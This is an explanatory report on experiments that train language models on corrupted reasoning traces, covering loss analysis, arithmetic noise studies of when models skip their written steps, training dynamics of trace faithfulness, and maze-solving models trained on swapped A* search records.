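# Do models trained on corrupted reasoning traces answer independently of the traces they write?

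## Reasoning traces, corrupted training data and what "faithful" means

A reasoning trace is the text or symbols that a language model writes between a problem and its final answer. Given a word problem about a bakery, a model may write out a multiplication and a subtraction before it states a total. People who build, debug or supervise such models often treat the trace as an account of how the model got its answer. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this assumption by training models on examples in which the final answer is right but the reasoning before it is wrong, scrambled or taken from another problem. They then look at what the models write and how often they answer correctly.

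### How a model learns to write a trace

A language model works on tokens, short units such as a word, part of a word, a number or an operator. For any sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. In training, a program runs through many example sequences and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

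To train on traces, researchers lay out each example as one sequence with three parts: problem, trace, answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against describing such text as "thinking", contrast these triples with the pairs of problem and solution used in ordinary fine-tuning. In the layout that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, special tokens open and close the trace, and the model learns to produce those tokens too. The probability of everything after the problem splits into two factors:

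P(trace, answer | problem) = P(trace | problem) × P(answer | problem, trace)

The second factor is the important one here. When the model learns to produce the answer, its context contains both the problem and the trace, and the training objective doesn't specify which to use. The model could take the result from the last line of the trace, work it out directly from the problem, or mix the two. During training, the trace comes from the data set. At test time, researchers supply only the problem, and the model writes its own trace and then an answer. For comparison, they often train a second model, called a no-trace baseline, on the same problems to give only the answer.

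Some experiments train a model from scratch, starting from random parameters, so everything it can do comes from the experiment's own data. These models are small. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) uses a three-layer network and arithmetic chains of eleven tokens, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with 124 million parameters for synthetic school mathematics. Other experiments fine-tune a model that has already learned from a large body of text. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) does this with two models of between one and two billion parameters. Fine-tuned models are closer to the ones people use, but their results are harder to interpret because the model may have been able to solve the problem before it was trained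 on the experiment's traces. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), which trains most of its maze-solving models from scratch, counts unknown pretraining data among the major confounding factors in fine-tuning.

Reasoning traces can come from people, from a search program that prints its own steps, or from another language model. Developers usually filter the model-generated traces, and a common filter keeps every trace that ends in the right answer without checking the steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and a program rewards the successful ones, often works the same way. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the reward typically depends on the answer, with no guarantee that the trace is correct. Ordinary training can therefore unintentionally include wrong traces followed by right answers. The experiments with deliberate corruption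 are an extreme version of this.

### Why people read traces as records

The habit of reading a trace as an explanation of the model's answer goes back at least to Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They found that large models solved many more problems when the prompt included a few worked examples, and they described the resulting traces as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". They added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They had some evidence for their description. Of 50 correct answers they checked by hand on school mathematics problems, 48 came with a logically and mathematically correct trace, and the other two were right by coincidence.

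Other reasons rest less on evidence. The trace comes before the answer, as working does on an exam paper, and it looks like human working, down to phrases such as "wait" and "aha". Kambhampati and colleagues object that a model trained on human writing will plausibly imitate the style of human working whatever purpose the tokens serve, and that recognising a few familiar phrases verifies very little. According to Puduppully and colleagues, such readings now inform debugging, the auditing of AI agents and claims about what models can do. Kambhampati and colleagues also report a study in which seeing a trace made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

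Early tests of the reading worked on prompts and on finished models. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, replaced the numbers in the worked examples with Greek letters. A 62-billion-parameter model still solved 25.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 27.4% with the original examples and 10.1% with no worked steps. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wrote plainly invalid worked steps and got 39.5% from a different model on the same benchmark, against 48.5% with valid steps and 15.4% with none. When that model answered correctly, its own steps were nearly always sound, unlike those in its prompt. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, found a similar pattern on 23 harder tasks. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*,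 cut short a model's own trace or inserted a mistake into it, and counted how often the answer changed. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems but less than 10% of the time on school science questions. None of these studies trained a model on corrupted traces. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model can disregard bad examples and fall back on what it learned before. A model trained to produce bad traces is much less able to do this.

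### Kinds of corruption

In an invented problem, a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, sells 9 rolls and then bakes 5 more. How many rolls does the baker have? The answer is 20 in every version of the training example.

| Kind of trace | Text between the problem and the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. 15 + 5 = 20. | 20 |
| Swapped | 7 × 8 = 56. 56 − 12 = 44. 44 + 3 = 47. | 20 |
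| Shuffled (first two sentences) | = 24 9 × . 15 4 − 24 = 6 . 15 + 5 = 20. | 20 |
| Incorrect | 4 + 6 = 10. 10 + 9 = 19. 19 − 5 = 14. | 20 |
| Randomly replaced step | 4 × 6 = 71. 24 − 9 = 15. 15 + 5 = 20. | 20 |

A swapped trace is sound reasoning about a different problem, such as one about passengers on a train. Valmeekam and colleagues produce such data by permuting traces among problems, so that problem 4, for example, gets the trace of problem 1. The traces keep their form and some general information about the domain, but have no link to the particular problem they are paired with.

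To shuffle a valid trace, Puduppully and colleagues put all the tokens of its opening sentences in random order as a single block and leave the remaining sentences alone. The block is unreadable, but every number in it still belongs to the right problem, and the intact ending may still state the result. A model could in principle get a good deal of information from a shuffled trace that it could never get from a swapped one.

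An incorrect trace is about the right problem but makes false claims about it. The one in the table applies the wrong operations to the baker's numbers. Bhambri and colleagues build incorrect traces for questions about a short text. One question asks where else a man worked while he was employed at a certain university. The correct trace gives the question type ("during") and quotes the sentence about his museum job, which overlaps with the university post. They build the incorrect version by choosing a wrong type and a wrong sentence, and keep the museum as the answer.

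Random replacement looks like the mildest of these changes because it alters only one number. Wang, Alazali and Zhong use chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where the arithmetic wraps around after 96, so −1 becomes 96. With a set probability, they replace the 18 with a random number and leave the answer at 96.

Experiments differ in their terminology and in how much of the training data they corrupt. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), "shuffling" means putting whole reasoning steps in the wrong order while leaving each step readable. The researchers also tried replacing digits at random and inserting steps from elsewhere. A researcher can corrupt every training example or only a fraction of them, and can corrupt all of a trace or only its opening. The written steps remain an excellent guide to the answer if one trace in a hundred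 contains a random number, but they are no guide if all the traces come from other problems.

### Four properties that are easily confused

An answer is correct if it matches the true solution. A trace is valid if it passes every check in a program that tests it against the problem and the rules for solving it. An answer depends on the trace if changing the trace but not the problem changes the answer. A trace is faithful if it accurately reports the computation that produced the answer. Any of the first three properties can hold without the next.

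The simplest case is a correct answer without a valid trace. For example, a model writes the train calculation from the table, ending in 47, and then answers 20. Whether a trace counts as valid depends on the checking program, which may be stricter or looser than a human marker. Puduppully and colleagues' program checks that each step refers only to quantities already defined, that it uses exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends at the quantity asked for. It does not check which operation combines two quantities. A trace that adds the rolls a baker sold instead of subtracting them, 24 + 9 = 33, would pass, so a trace can be valid by this test and still lead to a wrong answer.

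Suppose the model writes the valid trace and answers 20. A researcher then changes the second and third sentences to "24 − 9 = 11. 11 + 5 = 16." and lets the model answer again. If it still answers 20, its answer did not depend on those sentences, even though the original trace was valid. Wang, Alazali and Zhong define two pure cases. In stepwise reasoning, the model always computes the answer from the written step, regardless of the problem, while in skip-step reasoning it always computes the answer from the problem, regardless of the step. Shown 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19, a stepwise model answers 21 and a skip-step model answers 96. Both answer 96 on the uncorrupted chain, so a researcher has to change the step to distinguish them and cannot do so by reading ordinary output.

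An answer can depend on a trace that isn't faithful. For example, a model could work out 20 from the problem before writing anything, then write three sentences that multiply, subtract and end in "= 20", and copy that last number as its answer. Changing the written 20 to 30 would change the answer to 30, so the answer depends on the trace. But the written multiplication and subtraction played no part in producing the 20, and a reader who took them for the model's method would be mistaken.

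The four properties also do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. If a model really adds 4 and 6 and writes that it does, its trace is faithful but invalid. A model might also compute 24, 15 and 20 internally and only afterwards write those steps down. The written steps would be an accurate report, but editing them might not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues make the general point that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful.

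Faithfulness is by far the hardest of the four to establish. In the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people, and argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure only plausibility. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and would therefore fail a strict standard. Lanham and colleagues concede that they could not compare the trace with the model's internal process, because they had no separate access to it.

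Researchers have therefore tended to define "faithful" in terms of things they can measure. Wang, Alazali and Zhong give two definitions. Under the first, reasoning is faithful when the written step and the answer both match the correct chain, which in this report's terms means a valid trace and a correct answer. The second requires stepwise reasoning and a correct first deduction, which means dependence plus validity. Both are reasonable to study, but under the first definition a model could be "unfaithful" just by making a mistake and reporting it accurately. Puduppully and colleagues avoid the word for their own results and state that their experiments do not measure whether a trace is a faithful record. Researchers disagree about how much a wrong trace before a right answer proves about faithfulness.

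### The two questions

A researcher can count how often models trained on corrupted traces write corrupted traces themselves but still answer correctly. This requires problems with known answers and a program that checks the steps.

Counting correct answers does not show whether a model's answers are independent of the traces it writes. A model that writes the train calculation and answers 20 may be ignoring what it wrote, or it may be using some feature of the text that a human reader would not think to check. Comparison with the no-trace baseline helps only a little. If the model trained on corrupted traces does better, then something about training with traces or writing them was useful, but the content of any particular trace may still have made no difference to the answer. Testing whether it did requires changing the trace while keeping the problem the same.

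## What training on corrupted steps rewards, and when a model stops using what it writes

For some kinds of corrupted data, researchers can use the loss, the quantity that training lowers, to predict whether a model's answers will depend on its traces.

### The two terms of the loss

For one training example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to everything after the problem. That probability is a product of two factors, so the loss is a sum of two terms:

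loss = −log p(trace | problem) − log p(answer | problem, trace)

The trace term falls when the model gets better at predicting the traces in the data, whatever their quality. The answer term falls when the model gets better at predicting the answer from the problem and the trace.

On average, a loss of this kind is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, q. The excess over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the model's probabilities. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical.

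Suppose that every training trace comes from another problem picked at random. The trace is then independent of both the problem and the answer, so q(trace | problem) = q(trace). For the answer,

q(answer | problem, trace) = q(problem, answer) × q(trace) / (q(problem) × q(trace)) = q(answer | problem)

The best predictor writes a generic trace, which fits the baker's problem no better than any other, and then answers from the problem alone. Replacing that trace with another generic one would not change its answer.

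Valid traces lead to a less definite prediction. The baker's problem already fixes the answer at 20, so a model that can solve it directly reaches the lowest possible answer term without using the trace. A model that copies the trace's last number reaches it too. Zhong (2026), in *emergent reasoning*, makes the same point about error-free arithmetic data. The loss also doesn't determine what a model does with an edited trace, because valid training data never pair the baker's problem with a trace that ends in 47. Swapped data often contain such pairs, and following the trace on them raises the loss.

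This derivation describes the best possible predictor, which a finite network may never match. A transformer, the usual type of network in language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation may not fit into the computation available before the answer. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model to give only answers, it solved just 24.7% of school mathematics problems that need fifteen operations, although the problems contained all the necessary information. A model trained on valid traces solved 98.8% of them.

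The derivation also doesn't show that the extra token positions go unused. The network computes something at every position, and later positions can use the results, so a model might give the same answer after any generic trace and still do worse with no trace at all. Puduppully and colleagues' swapped-trace model shows no such benefit. It got 81.7% of problems of familiar length correct, while the no-trace baseline got 87.6%. Their model trained with 30% of each trace's sentences shuffled got 98.6%, so a trace can help even when its opening is unreadable. But the shuffled tokens came from the right problem and a readable ending followed them, so those traces were far from independent of the answer.

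A deliberately false trace isn't fully independent of the right answer either. If a question has ten candidate facts, one of them right, and the training traces always name a wrong one, a model with no other knowledge would guess right one time in ten without the trace. With the trace, it can rule out the fact named there and guess right one time in nine. The answer term falls only slightly, from log 10 (about 2.30) to log 9 (about 2.20), but with only two candidates, a false trace would identify the right one. Errors that follow a fixed rule can also carry a lot of information. If a trace always adds where it should multiply, it still contains the right numbers, and a model could learn to undo the mistake.

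These gains depend on traces that come from the data. A trace that the model writes itself can't add information about the answer that the problem lacks. It can only record what the model has already computed. For example, a model that picks a fact at random will name a wrong one nine times in ten, but to name a wrong one every time, it must already have computed which fact is right.

### Arithmetic with errors in the problem and in the step

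Wang, Alazali and Zhong's February 2026 study covers traces that are more reliable guides to the answer than swapped traces, which are useless, but less reliable than valid ones, which are always right. Each chain starts with a × b − c for three random numbers, as in 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so results wrap around after 96. The researchers trained small transformers on two million such chains and counted the loss only from the first arrow onwards, so the models never had to predict the problem.

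The training data can contain deliberate errors in two places, the problem and the written step. Prompt noise (ε1) is the probability that random numbers replace numbers in the problem. Step noise (ε2) is the corresponding probability for the written step. The answer always comes from the original chain. After step noise, as in 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96, only the problem leads to the right answer. After prompt noise, as in 2 × 50 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, only the step does. Varying the two noise levels changes how much a model gains by relying on one source over the other.

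With ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1, a model that finishes the written subtraction is right about 90% of the time. A model that recomputes the answer from the problem is right about 99% of the time. The noise levels also determine roughly what each strategy costs in the answer term, if every corrupted expression leads to a random answer:

| How the model answers | Correct answers | Average answer term |
|---|---|---|
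| From the written step | 90% | 0.77 |
| From both if they agree, otherwise spreading its probability over all 97 numbers | 89% | 0.50 |
| From the problem | 99% | 0.10 |
| By the best possible combination of problem and step | 99% | 0.04 |

The best combination of the step and a result recomputed from the problem is no more accurate than the recomputed result alone, but it has a lower loss because its probabilities are better calibrated. When the two disagree, the recomputed result is right about 91% of the time and the step about 8%, and the best predictor assigns its probabilities accordingly. Even at these noise levels, then, minimizing the loss leaves a small dependence on the step.

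### Four measures of skipping

Wang, Alazali and Zhong use two measures that require only a model's ordinary output. They call these reasoning inconsistency ratios:

RIR1 = outputs with a wrong step and a right answer / all outputs with a wrong step

RIR2 = outputs with a wrong step and a right answer / all outputs with a right answer

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, writes a wrong step in 100 of them, and gets 990 answers right, including 95 that follow a wrong step. RIR1 is 95%, because the model answers correctly in 95 of the 100 problems with a wrong step. RIR2 is only 9.6%, because 95 of the 990 right answers follow a wrong step. RIR2 can't be large unless the model writes many wrong steps, so the researchers divide it by the share of wrong steps when they compare models trained at different noise levels.

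For the other two measures, the researchers intervene by changing the numbers in a step the model has written, then compare the model's predictions before and after the change. The interventional non-flip rate (INR) is the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer stays the same. It is close to 0 in stepwise reasoning and 1 in skip-step reasoning. The interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS) is the average KL divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities. A high IDS means the answer depends strongly on the step.

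IDS can detect dependence that INR misses. The best predictor in the table above always ranks the problem's answer first, so its INR would be close to 1. But a changed step would lower the probability of that answer from nearly 100% to about 91%, which IDS would measure.

An answer can also fail to flip even when the model uses the changed step, which complicates one of the paper's further experiments. The researchers used chains of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, modulo 38, and looked separately at problems where c is 0, 2 or 19, because the answer is often easy to guess without working out d. IDS was lower and RIR1 higher on these problems than on the full set, and the researchers concluded that such shortcuts encourage skipping. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 for every value of d, and if c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is odd or even. A model that followed every step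 would therefore often keep its answer after a change to d, so at least part of the difference could arise without any skipping.

### The noise threshold and the simpler route

On error-free data, the models reasoned stepwise. Their INR was 0, and their IDS was 24.7, meaning that changing a step reduced the probability of the original answer to almost zero. The loss alone can't explain this result, because skipping the step would have been equally accurate.

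The researchers then trained models at prompt noise levels of 1%, 10%, 30% and 50%, with step noise ranging from none to 70%. At each level of prompt noise, models kept some stepwise reasoning until step noise passed a threshold, after which the measures of skipping rose sharply. The threshold depends on the prompt noise, because recomputing from the problem offers little advantage when the problem itself is often wrong. At 1% prompt noise, the threshold is below 10% step noise, since the model trained with that combination ended up skipping. The pattern was similar with a modulus of 83.

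Zhong reports that stepwise reasoning persists even when step noise is slightly higher than prompt noise. The loss already favours answering directly from the problem at that point, so something else must keep the models reasoning stepwise. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of this kind of training to find simpler functions first. Computing 96 from 18 − 19 takes one subtraction, whereas computing it from 2 × 9 − 19 requires the network to combine a multiplication and a subtraction in a single prediction.

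To test the explanation, they made the problems harder to solve directly but no harder to solve from the written step. The new problems have the form (a + b) × c − d modulo 29, and the written step computes (a + b) × c. A model that skips the step now has to combine three operations, while a model that uses it still needs only one. The models skipped the step less often and kept using it at higher noise levels. Simplicity bias predicts this result, but one extra operation is a small change to extrapolate from when real traces can run to hundreds of sentences.

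The models depended on the simple expression even when it was further from the answer, which rules out the explanation that they rely on whichever expression is closest. The researchers tested this by reversing the order on error-free data, so that a chain reads 18 − 19 → 2 × 9 − 19 → 96. The simple expression was now the problem, and changing it gave an INR of 0 and an IDS of 26.0. The models ignored the complicated expression, now the written step.

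The inconsistency ratios behaved very differently in this experiment, with RIR1 rising from 0 to 1.00 and RIR2 from 0 to 0.99. Most of that rise comes from the design of the task. The expression 18 − 19 doesn't determine whether the original multiplication was 2 × 9, 3 × 6 or something else, because exactly 96 pairs of numbers multiply to 18 modulo 97. Even a model that always wrote a correct multiplication would match the expected one about once in 96 attempts, so about 99% of its right answers would count as following a wrong step. A high inconsistency ratio can therefore reflect either a false step or one that the problem doesn't determine.

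### From using the step to skipping it

To see how skipping develops, Wang, Alazali and Zhong followed a model with 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise through 62,500 training steps. At successive points they gave it chains in which the problem and the written step disagreed, and compared its answer probabilities with those of an ideal stepwise model, an ideal skip-step model and a model that assigns equal probability to all 97 answers.

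Within the first thousand training steps, the model learned where to put operators and arrows. It then reasoned stepwise, reaching about 90% accuracy, the ceiling for a model that relies on the written step. In the next phase, which the researchers call mixed reasoning, it gave a confident answer if the problem and the written step agreed and spread its probability almost evenly over all the numbers if they didn't, and accuracy stayed flat. Finally, the model began to answer from the problem regardless of the written step, and accuracy rose to about 99%.

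The values in the table above explain this order. Moving from stepwise to mixed reasoning lowers the answer term from about 0.77 to 0.50. The model doesn't get more answers right, but it stops being confidently wrong when the step is corrupted. Moving to skip-step reasoning then lowers the term to about 0.10. The researchers measured a temporary rise in the model's uncertainty during the mixed phase, while its training loss kept falling. Most of the sharp drops in the loss came at the transitions between phases.

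They describe the mixed phase as implicit self-verification. The network's activity at the answer position differed more between consistent and inconsistent chains as this phase developed, and the difference shrank when the model moved on to skipping. The network evidently compared the two results, but it didn't correct the step, and the comparison largely disappeared once the network had learned to rely on the problem. Zhong connects this to how large models check their own reasoning, but a three-layer network's uncertainty about a subtraction is weak evidence for that.

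Other noise levels stopped the process earlier. With 10% prompt noise and 1% step noise, the model settled on stepwise reasoning, which is the better strategy there. With both at 10%, it stayed in the mixed phase. The researchers explain this mainly by saying that a combination of the two sources gives the lowest loss. That is true of the best combination, which would give each of the two conflicting answers a probability of about 47%. But spreading probability over all 97 numbers would give an average loss of about 0.87, more than the 0.77 for trusting either source alone. The paper's appendix confirms that the model had not reached the best predictor by the end of training, and the researchers suspect that it was stuck at a poor solution that small adjustments could not easily escape.

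Kambhampati and colleagues describe a possibly related pattern in mazes, where accuracy is high after training on fully correct or fully swapped traces and is lower when the data mix the two.

The timing of the phases varied between runs on three training sets generated in the same way, and sometimes the models ended in different phases. A larger, five-layer network passed through stepwise reasoning quickly and was skipping the step by 10,000 training steps, without a visible mixed phase. On a harder version of the task, modulo 113, the same five-layer network went through all the phases. Skipping seems to come sooner when a network has more capacity relative to the task.

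The task also makes it unusually easy for a model to skip the written steps. It has only 97³ = 912,673 possible problems, so two million random examples would cover almost nine-tenths of them. A model that sees most problems during training is more likely to learn to answer them directly than one that faces new problems every time.

### A gap that closes with more training

Wang, Alazali and Zhong warn that prolonged training may make reasoning less faithful. By contrast, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, suggest training for longer, because they found that models produced many right answers with wrong traces in the middle of training and that this mismatch later went away.

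Their models are twelve-layer transformers, trained from scratch for up to 200,000 steps on facts about 1,000 invented entities. No traces are corrupted. In the comparison task, the model might have to pick the tallest of Alice, Bob and Chloe. The trace lists their heights, 65, 72 and 68, and the answer is Bob. In sorting, the model puts the entities in order. In composition, it follows a chain of relations, for example from a person to an employer to a city to a country. In intersection, it finds the one entity that meets several conditions.

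During training, the models see the individual facts about every entity, but they see questions that combine facts for only 90% of the entities. The researchers test them on combinations of the remaining 10%. At the end of training, the models did as follows on these unfamiliar combinations:

| Task | Correct answers, trained with traces | Correct answers, no-trace baseline | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
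| Comparison, 3 entities | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Sorting, 3 entities | 92% | 18% | 99% |
| Sorting, 4 entities | 83% | 4% | 98% |
| Composition, 2 relations | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Intersection, 2 conditions | 1% | 0% | 93% |

Pengmei and colleagues define the unfaithfulness gap as the share of correct answers minus the share of outputs with both a correct trace and a correct answer. In comparison and sorting, the gap starts near zero, widens to a peak and then closes. The peak is higher for questions with more entities. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models find a shortcut to the answer before they learn to follow the written procedure.

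The gap measures how often traces and answers are correct together, but a model can rely entirely on a slightly wrong trace and still answer correctly. If it writes the heights as 65, 71 and 68, the trace fails the check because one height is wrong, but Bob is still the tallest, so a model that reads its answer off the trace gets it right. Longer lists give more opportunities for such harmless errors, which might also explain why the peak grows with the number of entities. In sorting, the researchers also give partial credit for answers with some entities in the right place, but require the whole sequence to be correct for the combined score. A perfect trace followed by a partly correct order therefore adds to the gap.

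The speed of learning is also evidence against a shortcut that bypasses the trace. On one version of the comparison task, the model trained with traces reached half of its final accuracy after about 16,000 training steps. The no-trace baseline took about 120,000 steps to reach half of its own, lower final accuracy, and the curve fitted to its results is still close to zero at 16,000. If answering without a trace is that slow to learn, the trace-writing model's early correct answers probably depended partly on the trace. However, practice with traces could have helped the model learn the shortcut faster.

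Pengmei and colleagues replaced the network's internal state at one position at a time to see which parts mattered. In comparison and sorting, they found no single position that the answer clearly depended on in models that write traces. In composition, they found a clear sequence of important positions. These tests don't show whether an answer would follow an edited trace, such as one that gives Bob's height as 60.

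### Why training can move models in either direction

The two studies are compatible, partly because they measure different things. A skip-step model can write a correct step and then work out the correct answer directly from the problem. It would have no unfaithfulness gap as Pengmei and colleagues define it, but its INR would be 1. The gap can therefore close whether the model's dependence on its written steps grows, falls or stays the same.

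The training data also differ. In the arithmetic run where the model ended up skipping the written step, that step was wrong ten times as often as the problem, so relying on the step was penalized on every corrupted example. Pengmei and colleagues' traces are always right, so their models are never penalized for using them. The models that Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained on error-free data kept using the step, as one would expect if step noise caused the others to skip it.

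Finally, a model can skip its trace only if the network can learn to compute the answer directly. Three-layer transformers learned to do this for a × b − c. In the composition task, the no-trace baseline never answered an unfamiliar question correctly, while the model trained with traces succeeded within about 3,000 steps. Continued training on such a task would therefore not produce a workable shortcut, at least in a network of that size. The comparison task is less clear-cut, because the no-trace baseline eventually reached 91%. Late in training, a trace-writing model could have shifted towards computing answers directly without any visible change in the gap.

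A study of a different kind of reasoning step also suggests that the direction depends on the task. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) follows models during training that gradually replaces written steps with hidden states, which are lists of numbers that the network feeds back into itself without turning them into words. Each question describes a set of links and asks which of two destinations is reachable. The researchers changed a link so that the other destination became the right answer, and counted how often a model that had been right before followed the change. During the stages with two and then three hidden steps, accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of changes that the model followed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Delaying the move to hidden steps also delayed this fall.

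This test changes the problem, so a model that skipped its hidden steps but properly recomputed the answer would pass it. The failures suggest that models use shortcuts that don't track the links. Jin and colleagues also replaced the hidden states with random noise, which is closer to changing a trace. On the questions about links, the noise affected answers less as training went on. On school mathematics problems, its effect also declined during training when models chose between two given answers, but it grew during training when they had to produce the number themselves.

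## Mazes solved after search records from other mazes

According to the loss argument, a model trained only on traces from other problems should write a generic trace and then answer from the problem alone. Mazes allow a strict check of these traces because a program can follow a written search line by line and find the first false move. Valmeekam and colleagues first posted their maze study in May 2025 and published a revised version, with some considerably different results, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

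### The mazes and the written search

Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid of cells, each either free or a wall. The model receives the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, and has to give a path that moves up, down, left or right one cell at a time. A path is correct if it stays on free cells and ends at the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

The researchers trained one set of models on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which connects cells by random walks and erases every loop, so only one route joins any two cells without doubling back. They trained another set on mazes in the style of Searchformer (SF-style), an earlier project in which transformers learned from search traces. The generator for these mazes turns between 30% and 50% of the cells into walls at random and discards any maze without a solution. SF-style mazes can contain loops, so they may have more than one correct path.

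The traces come from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored. For each cell, it adds g, the number of moves from the start, to h, an estimate of the moves still needed. The estimate is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. At each step, A* takes the cell with the lowest total off the open list, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the list. When it closes the goal, it works backwards to recover the path.

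The program prints a line each time it adds a cell to the open list ("create") or closes a cell. In an invented 3 × 3 maze, the start is at (0, 0) and the goal is at (2, 0), with a wall between them at (1, 0). The two numbers after each pair of coordinates are g and h.

| Lines of the trace | Step in the search |
|---|---|
| close 0 0 c0 c2 | Close the start, which would be two moves from the goal if there were no wall |
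| create 0 1 c1 c3 | Add its only free neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c3 | Close that cell |
| create 0 2 c2 c4, create 1 1 c2 c2 | Add two neighbours, with totals of 6 and 4 |
| close 1 1 c2 c2 | Close the one with the lower total |
| create 1 2 c3 c3, create 2 1 c3 c1 | Add two more, with totals of 6 and 4 |
| close 2 1 c3 c1 | Close the one with the lower total |
| create 2 0 c4 c0, create 2 2 c4 c2 | Add the goal and one other cell |
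| close 2 0 c4 c0 | Close the goal |

The resulting path goes around the wall in four moves. Searches of full-sized mazes are far longer, and the researchers allowed their models up to 32,000 tokens.

The models used the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight language model, but with a vocabulary of 944 tokens made for mazes. The smaller vocabulary reduced the model from about 500 million parameters to about 380 million. The models were trained from scratch, and the main experiments used 250,000 training steps on 500,000 problems. The clean and swapped data differed only in which trace accompanied each maze.

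### The program that checks a trace

The checking program replays a trace on the actual maze and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects a trace if it can't parse a line, or if the search enters a wall, jumps to a non-adjacent cell, or never closes the goal. It also rejects a trace that closes a cell missing from the open list or returns to one already closed. Another category, trace-plan mismatch, covers traces that obey the rules of the search but are followed by a different path from the one the search found.

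An earlier version of the paper also treats it as an error to close a cell while another cell on the open list has a lower total. Choosing the lowest total distinguishes A* from less directed search methods. The published breakdown of errors has no such category, so some traces that pass may explore cells in the wrong order.

Valmeekam and colleagues report trace validity as a share of correct answers, not of all outputs. A model with 50% accuracy and 80% validity therefore produces both a valid trace and a correct path on 40% of mazes.

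### Accuracy with valid, swapped and no traces

On new Wilson mazes, the no-trace baseline found a correct path 10.0% of the time and the clean model 79.9%. The swapped-trace model reached 83.3%, and none of its traces were valid.

The 3.4-point difference between the last two is too small to show that swapped traces are better. In an earlier version of the paper, with the same number of problems but 200,000 training steps, the clean model reached only 31.9% and the swapped-trace model 70.3%. The gap shrank from 38 points to 3 in the later version, mostly because the new clean model was much better than the old one. The size of the gap evidently depends on the details of training.

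The gap between 10.0% and 83.3% is harder to dismiss, because the two models trained on the same mazes and paths, and a trace about an unrelated maze adds no information about the maze being solved. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the trace acts as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not people can interpret it.

Swapped traces don't always bring this benefit. In school mathematics, Puduppully and colleagues' swapped-trace model did slightly worse than their no-trace baseline. The earlier version of the maze paper also tests models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers trained on 50,000 small puzzles with two boxes and tested on puzzles with longer solutions than average. The no-trace baseline solved 18.1% of them, the clean model 1.1% and the swapped-trace model 2.3%. Both kinds of trace made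 the model far worse, and the two scores are too close to zero to show which kind is better, though the researchers count this as another case where valid traces do no better than swapped ones.

### Results on other kinds of maze

The researchers tested their models on five kinds of maze, three of them made by generators not used for training. Two of these generators, Kruskal's algorithm and randomized depth-first search (DFS), make mazes without loops, and DFS mazes tend to have long corridors with few branches. The third, the Drunkard's Walk, starts from solid wall and carves out cells along a random walk, which leaves cave-like chambers.

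The differences are largest for models trained on SF-style mazes. The table gives the share of correct paths. To see how much the results depend on chance, the researchers repeated training with different random starting parameters (second start) and, for the swapped-trace model, with a different permutation of the traces.

| Test mazes | Clean | Swapped | Clean, second start | Swapped, second start | Swapped, second permutation |
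|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% | 42.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 54.9% | 49.6% |
| DFS | 19.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% | 30.7% | 28.8% |
| Drunkard | 62.1% | 95.4% | 66.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| SF-style | 56.2% | 89.1% | 64.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

On Drunkard mazes, the original swapped-trace model solved 95.4% and the clean model 62.1%. With the repeat runs included, a gap of more than 20 points remains there and on SF-style mazes, the kind that all these models trained on, so the advantage of swapped traces is not limited to unfamiliar mazes. On Wilson mazes, the ranges overlap: one of the swapped-trace runs (42.8%) did worse than one of the clean runs (43.3%). Valmeekam and colleagues call the results statistically robust, but two or three runs support only the large gaps.

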